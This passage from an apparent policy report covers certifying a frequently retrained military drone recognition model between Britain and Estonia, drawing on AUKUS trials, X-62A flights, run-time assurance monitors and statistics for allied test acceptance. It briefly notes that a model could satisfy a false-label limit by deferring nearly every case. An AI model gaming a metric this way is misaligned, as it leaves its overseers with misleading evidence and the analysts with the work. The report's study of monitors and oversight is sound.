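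Tighter release thresholds reduce the risk of a bad release, but they require more footage and reject more updates. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad release by putting the new version on one drone before the others. A short trial on that drone is likely to reveal common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the drone films 50 buses a day for two weeks, 700 in all. If the model mislabels 1 bus in 100, the crew is almost certain to see at least one mistake. If it mislabels 1 in 1,000, the chance is only about 50 per cent.

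Rollback, or returning to the previous version, limits how long a fault lasts once someone has noticed it. It can't undo the effects of a shell the battery has already fired. It also works only if the old version is still safe, which it may not be if the developer retrained the model because the enemy had changed its equipment.

### How run-time assurance limits a model

Run-time assurance puts a simple, separately verified monitor between a complex component and whatever it controls. Suppose the Protector carried a learned autopilot as well as the recognition model, and the authorities wanted to keep it out of a neighbouring country's airspace. The arrangement would work like this:

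1. The autopilot proposes a command, such as flying straight ahead.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, height and speed from trusted sensors, and predicts whether a safe escape will still be possible if the aircraft obeys.
3. A switching rule passes the command on if the answer is yes and blocks it if the answer is no.
4. If the monitor blocks the command, a conventional autopilot takes over and flies a fallback manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from the border.

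The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. An aircraft that flies straight at a border with speed v, and turns away at a bank angle φ, needs a distance of

d = v·t + v² / (g·tan φ) + m

where t is the delay before the turn begins, g is the acceleration due to gravity and m is a margin for wind and position errors. At 100 metres per second, with a two-second delay, a 30-degree bank and a margin of 100 metres, the distance is 200 + 1,766 + 100, or about 2.1 kilometres. The monitor must take over by then.

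None of these quantities depends on the autopilot's weights. If engineers have shown that the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback are correct, the developer can retrain the autopilot every night and the aircraft will still turn back. The certified configuration consists of the monitor, the fallback and the limits, which stay the same while the model changes, so Britain and Estonia could jointly certify it once rather than after every retraining.

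A version of this has flown in F-16s since 2014. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. If that path is about to meet the terrain, the system flies the maneuver itself. This doesn't depend on why the aircraft is diving, so the system works equally well whether the pilot has fainted or is staring at a target.

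The monitor depends on trustworthy sensors, which is a problem where someone is jamming satellite navigation. The fallback must be safe from every situation in which the monitor might use it, but in combat a predictable climb to a safe height might take the aircraft straight into an air-defence radar's view. Even if the monitor keeps the aircraft out of the wrong airspace, a badly trained autopilot might push against the limits so often that the aircraft keeps turning round and is of no use.

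### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The best-known test of changing AI pilots inside fixed limits used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 with modified controls that let it imitate other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the jet, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test neural-network agents that developers had trained in simulators to fly air combat. In the first flights, in December 2022, agents flew the jet for more than 17 hours.

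By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights, and the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The flights ended with mock dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones.

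The teams could work this fast because the safeguards stayed the same. The agents had to respect flight limits and training rules, such as a minimum height and a minimum distance from the other jet. The aircraft could switch from the experimental controls back to its normal ones. Two safety pilots in the cockpit could also turn the AI off at any moment. DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights.

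That record is encouraging but short. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the clean-trials formula would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1 flight in 8 needs an intervention. The agents also changed between flights, so the figure would describe the whole arrangement rather than any one agent. Nobody certified the agents for service, and the programme's permission to experiment is a much weaker form of approval.

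The safety pilots are the hardest part to copy. A trained pilot can notice an agent behaving oddly long before it reaches a limit, which no simple monitor can do. The Protector has no one on board. Its crew sits in a ground station and sees the flight through a data link, which adds a delay and can fail.

### Why a monitor can't confirm a tank

A monitor can enforce a height limit or a border because it can measure the aircraft's position simply and independently. To check the label "tank", however, it would have to recognize the vehicle in the video, which is the problem the model was trained to solve. If a simple, verifiable program could do that reliably, the RAF would use it instead of the neural network.

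A program could partly check the model's identifications by estimating a vehicle's length from the drone's height and the camera's angle. A tank's hull is about 7 metres long and a city bus about 12, so the program could block a 12-metre "tank", but it would miss a 7-metre minibus labelled as one. It could also flag a "tank" doing 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway, or one parked in the known position of a friendly unit. These checks can stay fixed while the model changes, and they are inexpensive, so it makes sense to have them, although they catch only mistakes that are absurd in some measurable way.

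A second recognition model could act as the monitor, so that a label goes out only if both agree. If each model mislabels 1 bus in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 1 bus in 10,000. But if the second model also mislabels half of the buses that the first one mislabels, the rate is 1 in 200. Models trained on similar footage probably share many of their mistakes. The second model would also need its own updates and tests, so the authorities would have two changing systems to certify instead of one.

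That leaves human confirmation. An analyst who looks at the video before passing on a label sees it differently from the model, and if she catches nine wrong labels in ten, only one in ten reaches the battery. She may do worse on the cases that matter, such as a blurred shape under a net, which is hard for both her and the model. She also needs time to look. During an attack with hundreds of labels an hour, she could end up clicking "yes" without checking.

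Letting the model pass hard cases to the analyst would help her spend time where it is most useful. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops the mathematics for an AI that judges a series of scientific studies while its own decision procedure keeps changing. For each study, the AI can take a consequential action, take no action, or defer to a human expert. The guarantees limit how often it acts when it shouldn't. For the drone, the equivalent would be a limit on false "tank" labels that holds across updates, though a model could meet that limit by deferring nearly everything.

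### A joint change plan for the recognition model

The two approaches work better together, since a monitor can enforce parts of a procedure. A simple program on the drone's data link can check whether an approved version of the model produced a label and whether an analyst confirmed it, even though it can't determine whether the vehicle is a tank. The following plan for the recognition model combines both approaches. Both national authorities would sign it once, and its numbers are only examples.

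| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Approved use** | The model labels vehicles in daytime video over northern Europe. A British analyst confirms each label. The Estonian battery may use a label to direct its own observers, and may not fire on a label alone. |
| **Permitted changes** | The developer may retrain the model on new footage of the listed vehicle types. It may submit one candidate every 30 days, and a failed candidate counts. |
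| **Changes that need both signatures** | New vehicle types, night video, a new reporting threshold, local fine-tuning and any learning in flight. |
| **Tests** | British testers who do not work for the developer run the candidate on the aircraft's own type of processor. They use 5,000 recently filmed vehicles, of which Estonia supplies at least 1,000, and 2,995 newly filmed buses. The developer sees none of this footage beforehand. |
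| **Thresholds** | The candidate gets wrong no more than 33 of every 4,500 vehicles that the current version got right. It gets no more than 50 fewer of the 5,000 right than the first approved version. It labels no bus as a tank. If it misses any threshold, Britain does not release it. |
| **Notice to allies** | When testing ends, Britain sends Estonia the file's fingerprint, the sources of the training data, the results and every new mistake. Estonia has 14 days to object. |
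| **Staged release** | During those 14 days, the candidate labels each day's recorded video on the ground, and nobody acts on its labels. If neither country objects, both switch to it on the same day. |
| **Fixed limits** | A separately verified program blocks any label that lacks an approved fingerprint or an analyst's confirmation, or that comes from outside the agreed area. |
| **Rollback** | Either country may order it. It is automatic if analysts catch two buses labelled as tanks in one week. Crews reload the previous version before the next flight, and Britain tells Estonia within an hour. Analysts rerun stored video and send corrections. If the previous version is unsafe too, they label the video by hand. |
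| **Expiry** | The plan ends after 12 months, or at once if the drones move to another theatre. |

The limit of 33 is stricter than Britain's own rule in the July example, which allowed new mistakes on 1 per cent of the vehicles, or 45 out of 4,500. A version that really breaks 1 per cent of the old labels could easily score a little below 45 by luck, but it has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing with a limit of 33. A better version, which breaks 0.6 per cent, would pass about nine times in ten.

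Many developers would struggle to meet that limit. Yan and colleagues' networks were trained to avoid new mistakes and still made more than three times as many as the limit allows. A developer who retrained from scratch each month would probably fail every time. Keeping the old network and adding to it, as Fibresolve's maker did, might work better. However, the model would grow with each update, and it has to fit on the aircraft's processor.

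Chance alone will sometimes trigger the rollback rule. If the drones film 350 buses a week and the model mislabels 1 in 1,000, the permitted limit, analysts will see two or more mistakes in about one week in twenty, or two or three times a year. A threshold of one mistake would be too sensitive, since it would roll back such a model in nearly one week in three. If even one mislabeled bus got past the analyst, though, Estonia would presumably stop using the labels until someone had explained how it happened.

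The battery mainly gains time, because Estonia's 45-day review becomes a 14-day chance to object. Both countries switch versions together, so the battery always has labels it is allowed to use. If Estonia objects, the drones that support the battery keep the current version while the two countries argue about the new one. The drawback is that Estonia has to trust tests it did not run, to which it contributed only footage.

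The plan also leaves out the update soldiers would want most urgently. When a new rocket launcher appears at the front, adding it to the list requires both signatures, and an RAF detachment that fine-tuned the model by itself would break the rules. The authorities could write a faster path for new vehicle types, perhaps giving the new label only to British analysts at first. But they would then be approving a kind of change before anyone could test its effects.

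## What allies have tested together

Under the joint plan for the recognition model, British testers run every test and Estonia only supplies footage. Allies have often worked more closely than that, though "joint testing" can mean very different things. One country may rent another's test range, bring its own equipment and take the results home. Several countries may fly their drones in a joint trial, mainly to see whether the drones and their software work together. Or they may test one identified system against agreed requirements and record the results in enough detail for each national authority to use. The Estonian battery needs evidence from this last kind of testing, and allies have published very little of it for AI.

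### Renting a range and sharing results

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, publishes a yearly list of its test agreements with other countries. Its *International Test and Evaluation Program* covers fiscal year 2024, when the United States had memoranda with 12 countries and two groups of countries. A memorandum sets only the general terms, sometimes for 25 years, and the partners then sign a separate arrangement for each piece of work. DOT&E lists 33 documents in effect that year, which the table sorts by their titles.

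| Kind of document | Number | Example | What the partners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a partner's test facilities | 22 | Germany tries out an assault rifle in desert, cold and tropical conditions on American ranges | Mostly results for the visiting force's own equipment |
| Working group | 4 | The United States and Italy compare ways of testing autonomous vehicles | Shared methods and data |
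| Cooperative testing | 3 | The United States, Britain and Australia test the F-35 fighter together | Results from the same tests |
| Equipment transfer | 2 | The US Army sends Germany instruments for testing robotic vehicles | Measurements made in the same way |
| General memorandum | 2 | Japan agrees terms until 2049 | A basis for later projects |

Two-thirds of the documents let a force use another force's facilities. The visiting force pays for each use, an option that no other type of international agreement offers, according to *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021). Britain tested its Sky Sabre air-defence system this way at White Sands, New Mexico, in the summer of 2021. The British received data on how the system detected, ranked and engaged threats, but still had to decide for themselves whether it was ready for service.

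That summer, Canada used an American range to test a software upgrade for its CF-18 fighters, which was closer to the recognition model's problem. DOT&E recorded that the tests, which ran from 1 July to 5 August, checked whether the aircraft could pick up radar signals, identify and rank their sources, and defend itself. Five weeks is reasonable for a fighter upgrade, but a developer who retrains every month would have a newer model ready before the tests ended. The paperwork need not start again each time, because, as Stanley-Lockman points out, the standard arrangement can cover several test periods over several years.

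The Netherlands has an arrangement to evaluate its own F-35s at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Under another arrangement at Edwards, Britain, Australia and the United States share evidence as well as the range. They test the aircraft together, avoid repeating one another's tests and produce reports meant to help with airworthiness, accident investigation and combat performance. The three-country arrangement would be a good model for allies testing AI, though an F-35 changes more slowly than a neural network.

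One of the two group memoranda, the Multinational Test and Evaluation Program, covers the Five Eyes countries. In fiscal year 2018 DOT&E opened negotiations with Britain, France, Germany and Italy on a transatlantic version, which took effect on 20 January 2021 and runs until January 2046. Officials discussed adding other NATO members. The transatlantic agreement seems to have had no projects of its own by 2024, since every multilateral project on DOT&E's list included Australia, which is not a party to it.

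Estonia does not belong to it either, and none of the 33 documents is with Estonia. Britain and Estonia could still arrange their own tests, such as filming tanks on Salisbury Plain, without an American agreement.

None of the 33 descriptions mentions AI. The closest are working groups with Germany, since 2018, and Italy, since 2020, on instruments and procedures for testing autonomous vehicles. Stanley-Lockman argued in 2021 that the agreements suited AI well. A model that behaves predictably on an unfamiliar foreign range gives allies more reason for confidence than one tested only at home. She proposed working groups on documenting models and their data, attacks designed to fool models, and testing throughout a system's life. She also expected some allies to withhold results that revealed weaknesses in their systems.

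### The American and British laboratories

The main AI trials took place under research agreements. In December 2020 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) began a four-year partnership on AI and autonomy. They held their first demonstration on 18 October 2021, and Military Times' *US Air Force teams with UK on machine learning demo* (2021) reported it two days later.

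The demonstration simulated an American and a British brigade fighting side by side. Ripple's *U.S. and UK research labs collaborate on Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the laboratories combined 15 machine-learning algorithms, 12 American and British data sets, and five automated workflows for training and retraining models. The Americans supplied a platform for building, evaluating and deploying models. The British supplied "model cards", short descriptions that help a commander choose among models.

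Those figures are counts of components. They show that software from two countries could run on one platform, which is an achievement, but not how often any algorithm was right. Air & Space Forces Magazine asked AFRL what the algorithms did and had received no answer by press time. A certifier would therefore have known neither the algorithms' intended use nor their error rates.

The partners took their software into the field a year later. AFRL's *US, UK partnership demonstrates artificial intelligence technology* describes how 30 specialists trained models at Fort Irwin, California, in November 2022, using portable high-performance computers and data from American and British drones and ground vehicles. Their toolbox included a test and evaluation process, and their model cards described each algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. AFRL did not publish the tests, the pass marks or the cards.

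In December part of the team moved to Salisbury Plain and put the algorithms on a swarm of British drones. They retrained a model at the ground station and updated it while the drones were flying. The move from a Californian desert to an English winter was an excellent chance to measure how a change of scene affects accuracy. However, the laboratories released no comparison of the old and new models on the same Salisbury footage, which would have shown how much accuracy was lost in the move and how much the retraining restored.

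### Retraining in flight at Upavon

In April 2023 Australia joined Britain and the United States for the first AI trial under AUKUS. The trial was part of Pillar II, which covers advanced technologies such as AI and undersea drones. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), more than 70 people took part. British and Australian drones searched for vehicles including a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a small robotic vehicle, a self-propelled gun and an old Eastern Bloc infantry carrier.

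The three countries' teams developed models together, tested and evaluated them, and flew them on one another's drones. When the mission changed, they retrained the models to include new targets and passed the new versions to their partners. The trial therefore closely resembled the case of the recognition model, in which several nations share a model that changes during an operation.

None of the three governments released error rates from before or after the retraining. They also did not report how many times the drones observed each vehicle, how many old targets the updated models could no longer recognize, or what tests a new version had to pass before a partner's drone could use it. A certifier would need all of this information. Even three hundred correct labels for the same five vehicles would be weak evidence that the models could recognize other tanks.

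It is also unclear where the learning took place. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described "live retraining at the edge of models in flight". "The edge" means close to where people use the data, so the retraining could have happened on the drone or on a computer beside the runway. If the teams retrained the models on the ground and sent up finished files, as at Salisbury four months earlier, each drone ran a series of frozen models. Somebody could have recorded each file's fingerprint and briefly tested the file before sending it. If the weights changed on board, the trial involved online learning, and an authority would need each aircraft's logs to know which model it was running.

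### The AUKUS trials that followed

Later in 2023, a trial in South Australia focused more on trying to make the systems fail. British and American robotic ground vehicles, standing in for missile launchers and other unmanned vehicles, attempted missions while Australian scientists attacked them with electronic jamming, lasers and interference with their navigation. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) calls the trial successful but doesn't report how many missions the vehicles completed or which attacks worked.

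Still, it would interest a certifier that the Australians in that trial were attacking their partners' vehicles, which gave them some independence from the developers. Estonia could test the recognition model in a similar way by disguising its own vehicles and inviting the British to find them.

Dstl (2023) announced in December that British algorithms had processed data on American maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. Certification would then involve one country that makes the software and another that is responsible for the aircraft. Dstl said the work would allow timely analysis of large amounts of data, but gave no figures for speed or accuracy.

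The direct successor to the Upavon trial took place in February and March 2024 during Project Convergence, a large US Army experiment. Drones from all three countries flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained their models and loaded the new versions. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) describes the task as detecting targets for simulated strikes. An American official, Kimberly Sablon, said the partners no longer trained AI solely on American operational data. More varied data could well help a model work better in Europe or the Pacific, but it also means a certifier in one country has to ask about footage collected in two others.

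The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports "significant improvements" since April 2023 but gives no figures. It also doesn't specify whether the improvements are in the models' accuracy, the time needed to retrain them or the reliability of the data links. The government plans to put the technology on national platforms "once proven" but does not set out what would count as proof, so a certifier would have neither the results nor a requirement to compare them with.

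At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, an Australian P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting aircraft, ran jointly developed algorithms to analyse sound from sonobuoys, which are floating microphones dropped into the sea. The crew remained in control. The partners had tried out the algorithms in March during the US Navy exercise Black Widow. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) reports that the partners tested new versions "against each other", apparently during Black Widow.

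On the published evidence, that is the closest any of these trials came to a regression test. If two versions processed the same recordings, the navies could count the submarines that the old version found and the new one missed. After an exercise, they could also check the detections against the friendly submarines' logs. However, the Australians published no scores, only the claim that the algorithms let crews find submarines faster than human operators could alone. A certifier would also want the number of false alarms, since a program can be fast and still mistake whales for submarines.

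Also at Talisman Sabre, the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to help detect and delay a mock amphibious landing. The Australian Department of Defence describes the missions in general terms and gives no measurements. It also lists an experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026, in which drones from the partner countries sent data to a shared command hub in near real time. The battery would need a similar hub to receive labels, but the hub would show only that labels arrive, not how many are wrong.

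### A common baseline at sea

The most promising AUKUS plan for certification concerns naval drones. In the Maritime Big Play series of exercises, the three countries practise controlling one another's crewless vessels. In October 2024 operators in Australia controlled systems off the American coast, and operators in the United States controlled systems near Jervis Bay, Australia. An exercise that began in late 2025 involved more than 200 people and about 30 new technologies. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) wants the series to help produce common, open standards.

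The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (February 2026) set out plans for a shared approach to command-and-control software, a common baseline for autonomous systems, and a joint "test and reference environment" that simulates real operations. If all three navies ran every new version through the same simulated missions in this environment, they could see whether an update had broken something, without sending ships to sea each month.

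The announcement does not specify whether the baseline is a list of radio formats or a set of performance requirements, and only the second would help an authority decide whether software is good enough. The partners would also have to keep some missions secret from the developers, as with test footage. Even a good simulator has to be checked against trials at sea, because any source of noise it leaves out would be absent from every navy's tests of every version.

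*AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the partners returned to sea off Southern California in October 2026. One British product there was software that divides tasks among underwater drones. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) quotes its developer as saying that the drones can cooperate with less central control. This cooperation makes joint certification harder because what one drone does depends on the others. If Australia updated its drone's software, the British drone might behave differently even if its own software stayed the same.

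The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, credits Pillar II with important arrangements for experiments but expects people to judge it on what it delivers (*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver*, 2026).

### NATO's exercises and the agreement with Ukraine

NATO exercises have mostly tested connections between systems. In 2025, Royal Navy personnel tested data-sharing technology at CWIX, NATO's yearly exercise for checking that members' systems can communicate, and ways of controlling crewless systems at REPMUS, an exercise in Portugal. Such work helps a British drone send a label to an Estonian battery, but it doesn't test whether the label is right.

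NATO also has an innovation accelerator, DIANA, which connects companies with military experts and test sites. On 29 October 2026 DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine, its first with a country outside the alliance. The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026) reports that it will help Ukrainian developers deal with NATO's requirements and look for chances to test their products.

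The most relevant part for certifiers is a planned catalogue of drones, radars, electronic-warfare systems and ground robots. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and NATO DIANA sign a memorandum to deepen defense innovation cooperation* (2026), it should record each product's readiness, uses and test results in a common format, and Ukraine and NATO members will synchronise their catalogues. Some of the testing may take place in Ukraine. Tests there could provide the best available evidence on a recognition model, since a training range can't easily reproduce an enemy who changes camouflage every week.

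The memorandum provides a framework, not results. A catalogue entry for a learned system would also go out of date quickly. If the entry recorded that a drone's software finds 92 per cent of tanks, an Estonian officer would need to know which version was tested, in which month and against what camouflage.

### Why teams get different results from the same model

Civilian AI institutes have examined more closely how testers can disagree. An international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts not in a supplied text, and on skills in several languages.

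Using the same weights removes an obvious cause of disagreement, but teams may still word the instructions differently, allow more or less randomness in the answers, run a compressed copy of the model or mark the answers by different rules. These choices can matter a great deal. In Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab's tests of search grading, changing only the instructions more than halved the negative flip rate for one pair of models.

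The network's second exercise, in early 2025, tested two open models in ten languages, from French to Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. When the testers compared a language model's grading of the answers with that of human reviewers, they found that its reliability also varied by language. A gap between the Korean and Swahili results could therefore come from the tested model, the translation or the grading. The participants recommended culturally appropriate translations, more thorough checks of the automatic grader and clearer guidance for human graders.

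A third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents and their risks of leaking information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes focused more on how to run the tests than on the models' scores. That was probably wise, because an agent takes many steps, and a small early difference in its tools or time limit can change what it does later.

An image classifier is easier to compare. Given the same picture, weights, software and type of processor, it should nearly always produce the same label, so if British and Estonian testers got different labels from the same clip, they could look for a difference in the set-up. Scores from different footage are harder to compare because they also vary by chance. Suppose each country tests July's model on its own 1,000 vehicles and the true accuracy is 90 per cent in both places. The two scores will often differ by a point or two, and about one time in twenty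 by more than 2.6 points. A British score of 90 and an Estonian score of 88 would not show that the model was worse in Estonia, or that either team had made a mistake.

### Turning a trial into evidence

A trial like Upavon could produce evidence for several authorities without much extra flying. Unlike analysts in a war, the organisers of an exercise know where every vehicle is. If each tank carries a satellite tracker, the testers can label most of the video automatically, and labelling is usually the expensive part.

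Suppose Britain and Estonia retrain the recognition model halfway through an exercise:

1. Before the retraining, they agree on the requirements, save the current model and record its fingerprint. They do the same with the new version before it flies.
2. The drones keep all their video, and the testers set aside a part that nobody uses for training.
3. Afterwards, both versions label that part on the type of processor the aircraft carries.
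4. The testers compare the labels as in any paired test and give both authorities the counts, along with the weather, the camouflage and the clips on which the versions differed.

Britain and Estonia could then apply their own pass marks to the same counts. Detecting a two-point fall in accuracy could again take about 1,540 sightings. With 20 vehicles, the two countries would have to film each one 77 times, in different places, light and camouflage. Sightings of the same vehicle would still not be fully independent, so borrowing more vehicles would be better than filming the same ones again.

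If the AUKUS partners kept the video and model files from Upavon or Project Convergence, they could run the old and new models side by side on that video and may not need a new exercise.

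## When one ally can rely on another's test results

If the British test a new version alone, Estonia has to decide how much of their work to use in place of its own. This is usually called mutual acceptance, and it can mean accepting another country's data, its findings or its certificate. The table shows what Estonia would still have to decide in each case.

| What Estonia accepts | Example | What Estonia still decides |
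|---|---|---|
| Data | The model missed 30 of 1,000 tanks, with the video of each one | Whether the tests were relevant, whether 30 misses are too many, and whether to use the model |
| A finding | The model meets the requirement to miss no more than 5 per cent of tanks | Whether that requirement suits its battery, and whether to use the model |
| A certificate | This version is fit to label vehicles for an analyst to check | Whether its own use falls within the approved one |

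The argument for accepting a certificate needs five premises:

1. The tester is competent and independent.
2. The tested system is the one the ally will use.
3. The test conditions match those the ally will face.
4. Both nations tolerate the same risk.
5. The ally can inspect the evidence.

If all five are true, repeating the tests would waste time and footage. An ally that accepts only the data does not need all five, because it can adjust the results for its own conditions and apply its own limit on risk.

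### Competent and independent testers

Few countries have enough people to test everything themselves. At the European Defence Agency's airworthiness conference in October 2025, Commodore Neil Mathieson of Britain's Military Aviation Authority showed slides that listed a shortage of qualified staff and greater use of recognition of other authorities' work among the matters regulators must consider. If Britain is short of certifiers, a smaller ally such as Estonia would probably be unable to repeat every British test.

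Many allies would look first to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which Congress set up in 1983 to be independent of the armed services. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant work. An ally that had trusted American findings because this office backed them would have good reason to re-examine them.

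However, the size of the office is weak evidence about any particular test. The services' own test agencies run most operational trials, while DOT&E approves their plans and reviews the results. A small office could review one system thoroughly, but it would struggle with dozens of systems that change every month. Experience with missiles also doesn't make a team competent to test neural networks. The team has to notice, for example, when old test clips have ended up in the training data.

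Estonia could check the British testers directly by mixing, say, 200 clips of its own vehicles into the rest of the footage and seeing whether the testers report the right counts for those clips. Chemical and medical laboratories check one another in a similar way, using samples whose contents the organisers already know.

This would be a better check on competence than on independence. Testers who know that ministers want the drone in service next month could count every miss honestly but choose easy footage. To guard against that, Estonia would have to agree with the British beforehand on how they choose their clips.

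### The same system

NATO owns a small fleet of Global Hawks, which are large, high-altitude surveillance drones. They are based at Sigonella in Sicily, where the US Air Force also keeps Global Hawks. In a question printed with the German government's *Beschaffung und Flüge der NATO-Drohnen GLOBAL HAWK* (2016), opposition members of parliament cited a press report that the two versions were 95 per cent identical. NATO's version still needed its own certificate from Italy.

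Engineers can compare two drones by listing the parts that differ and examining each one. Knowing that two neural networks are 95 per cent identical would be of little use. Even with an identical network file, the Estonian drone could produce different labels if it used a different reporting threshold, so the British test results have to identify the settings as well as the file.

Applied strictly, this premise would rule out mutual acceptance for almost any system that changes every month, because the tested version would soon be out of service. A more workable rule would let Estonia rely on the tests if the drone runs the tested version or a later version that the British have compared with the tested one on the same footage. Neither rule would let Estonia rely on the tests if it retrained its own copy.

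### Open ground and forest

Suppose the recognition model misses 2 per cent of tanks in open ground and 12 per cent in forest. The British expect to find 90 per cent of their targets in the open, but the Estonian battery covers a wooded area where 70 per cent of targets are among trees. Each country's overall miss rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by where it finds its targets:

Britain: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

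Estonia: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%

The same model is therefore three times as likely to miss a tank for the Estonians. If both countries required a miss rate below 5 per cent, the model would pass in Britain and fail in Estonia, although neither country had made a mistake.

If Britain reported only its overall miss rate of 3 per cent, Estonia could not work out its own, because many combinations of open-ground and forest rates produce the same British figure. A model that missed no tanks in the open but 30 per cent in forest would miss 3 per cent for Britain and 21 per cent for Estonia. One that missed 3.3 per cent in the open and none in forest would miss 3 per cent for Britain and 1 per cent for Estonia. Estonia's miss rate could therefore be anywhere between 1 and 21 per cent. If Britain reported the rates for open ground and forest separately, Estonia could quickly calculate its own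 overall rate.

Separate rates also show whether an update helps both countries. If the next version missed 1 per cent in the open and 16 per cent in forest, Britain's overall miss rate would fall from 3 to 2.5 per cent, but Estonia's would rise from 9 to 11.5 per cent. Nobody could tell that from Britain's overall rate alone.

The forest figure has to come from enough tanks. Suppose the British film 1,000 tanks in the proportions they expect to meet, and the model misses 18 of 900 in the open and 12 of 100 in forest. The 95 per cent margin of error on a country's overall rate is roughly

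1.96 × √(Σ w²p(1 − p) / n)

where w is the share of that country's targets in each kind of terrain, p is the miss rate there, n is the number of tanks filmed there, and Σ means adding the results for the two terrains. The margin is 1.0 percentage points for Britain but 4.5 for Estonia, whose result depends mainly on the hundred tanks in forest. If the British filmed 500 tanks in each terrain instead, Estonia's margin would fall to 2.0 points and their own would rise only to 1.1. Planning the test with an ally in mind would cost them very little, but they would have to do it before they started filming.

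All this assumes that the model's miss rate in forest is the same for both countries, but an English oak wood in July may be quite unlike an Estonian spruce forest under snow. The testers could also separate the results by season, light and camouflage. If each had two categories, as terrain does, there would be sixteen combinations, and filming 500 tanks in each would take 8,000 tanks.

If enemy commanders learned that the model does badly among trees, they would move their tanks there, and both allies would face a different mix from the one they had planned for. As long as the two measured rates held, neither country's overall rate could exceed the 12 per cent measured in forest, so a cautious authority might use that figure.

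### The same tolerance for risk

Two countries can agree on an error limit and still need models with different error rates. Suppose both allow no more than 1 bus in 10,000 to be reported to the guns as a tank. If a British analyst catches nine wrong labels in ten, the British can accept a model that mislabels 1 bus in 1,000. If the Estonians used the labels without an analyst, they would need a model that mislabels only 1 in 10,000. By the clean-trials formula, demonstrating that rate would take 29,956 buses, compared with 2,995 for the British rate.

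A country's tolerance for faults also changes when it goes to war. At the European Defence Agency's conference, Airbus presented a wartime list of acceptable faults for the A400M, a military transport aircraft. Under the normal list, an aircraft with two failed audio units stays on the ground. Under the wartime list, it may make up to two flights, totalling no more than six hours, to escape danger, even though one more failure would cut off all its communications. Airbus still advises against flying if one leg of the landing gear has not locked down, because the gear might collapse during take-off.

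According to Mathieson's slides, British rules similarly let an operational commander order flying beyond the normal limits if the operation demands it, but the commander must be prepared to justify the decision afterwards. A British certificate issued in peacetime therefore may not reflect the risks that British forces would accept in a war, and Estonia might be at war before Britain is.

American and European policies on military AI have also diverged. ICDS (2026), a think tank in Tallinn, argues that European allies assumed American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would follow the principles NATO had agreed for responsible AI. In its view, the second Trump administration has since set aside many of the concerns behind those principles and put speed first, while Europeans care more about whether a system is safe, transparent and accountable. An American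 official who followed Hegseth's January memorandum could well approve a model that a European colleague would reject on the same evidence.

The contrast between the United States and Europe is probably less sharp in practice. The Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons still requires testing after changes, and European countries close to Russia have their own reasons to hurry. A change in American policy also doesn't alter existing test results, such as how many tanks a model missed. ICDS's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for Estonia to be wary of American certificates than to reject American test data.

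International law limits how far a state can rely on an ally's judgement. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Estonia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

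Lawyers could argue about whether a program that only labels vehicles is a "means of warfare", but a review seems at least prudent if the Estonian battery uses the labels to aim its guns. The reviewers would want to know how often the model mistakes buses for tanks, because the law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target. They could take that figure from British tests, but Estonia would have to reach its own legal conclusion.

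The two countries might also reach different conclusions because they have joined different treaties. Britain, unlike Estonia, has joined the convention that bans cluster munitions, so British approval of labels for artillery would assume different types of ammunition than Estonia's would.

### What Germany could not inspect

Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk drone in May 2013, partly because it lacked the evidence to certify the aircraft. Euro Hawk was a version of the American company Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk, with German sensors for intercepting radio and radar signals. According to Defense Industry Daily's *RQ-4 Euro Hawk UAV*, Germany ordered a prototype in January 2007 and received it in July 2011. The drone first flew with all its sensors in January 2013, in closed airspace. Germany's plans also required flights in ordinary airspace, for which the drone needed a certificate.

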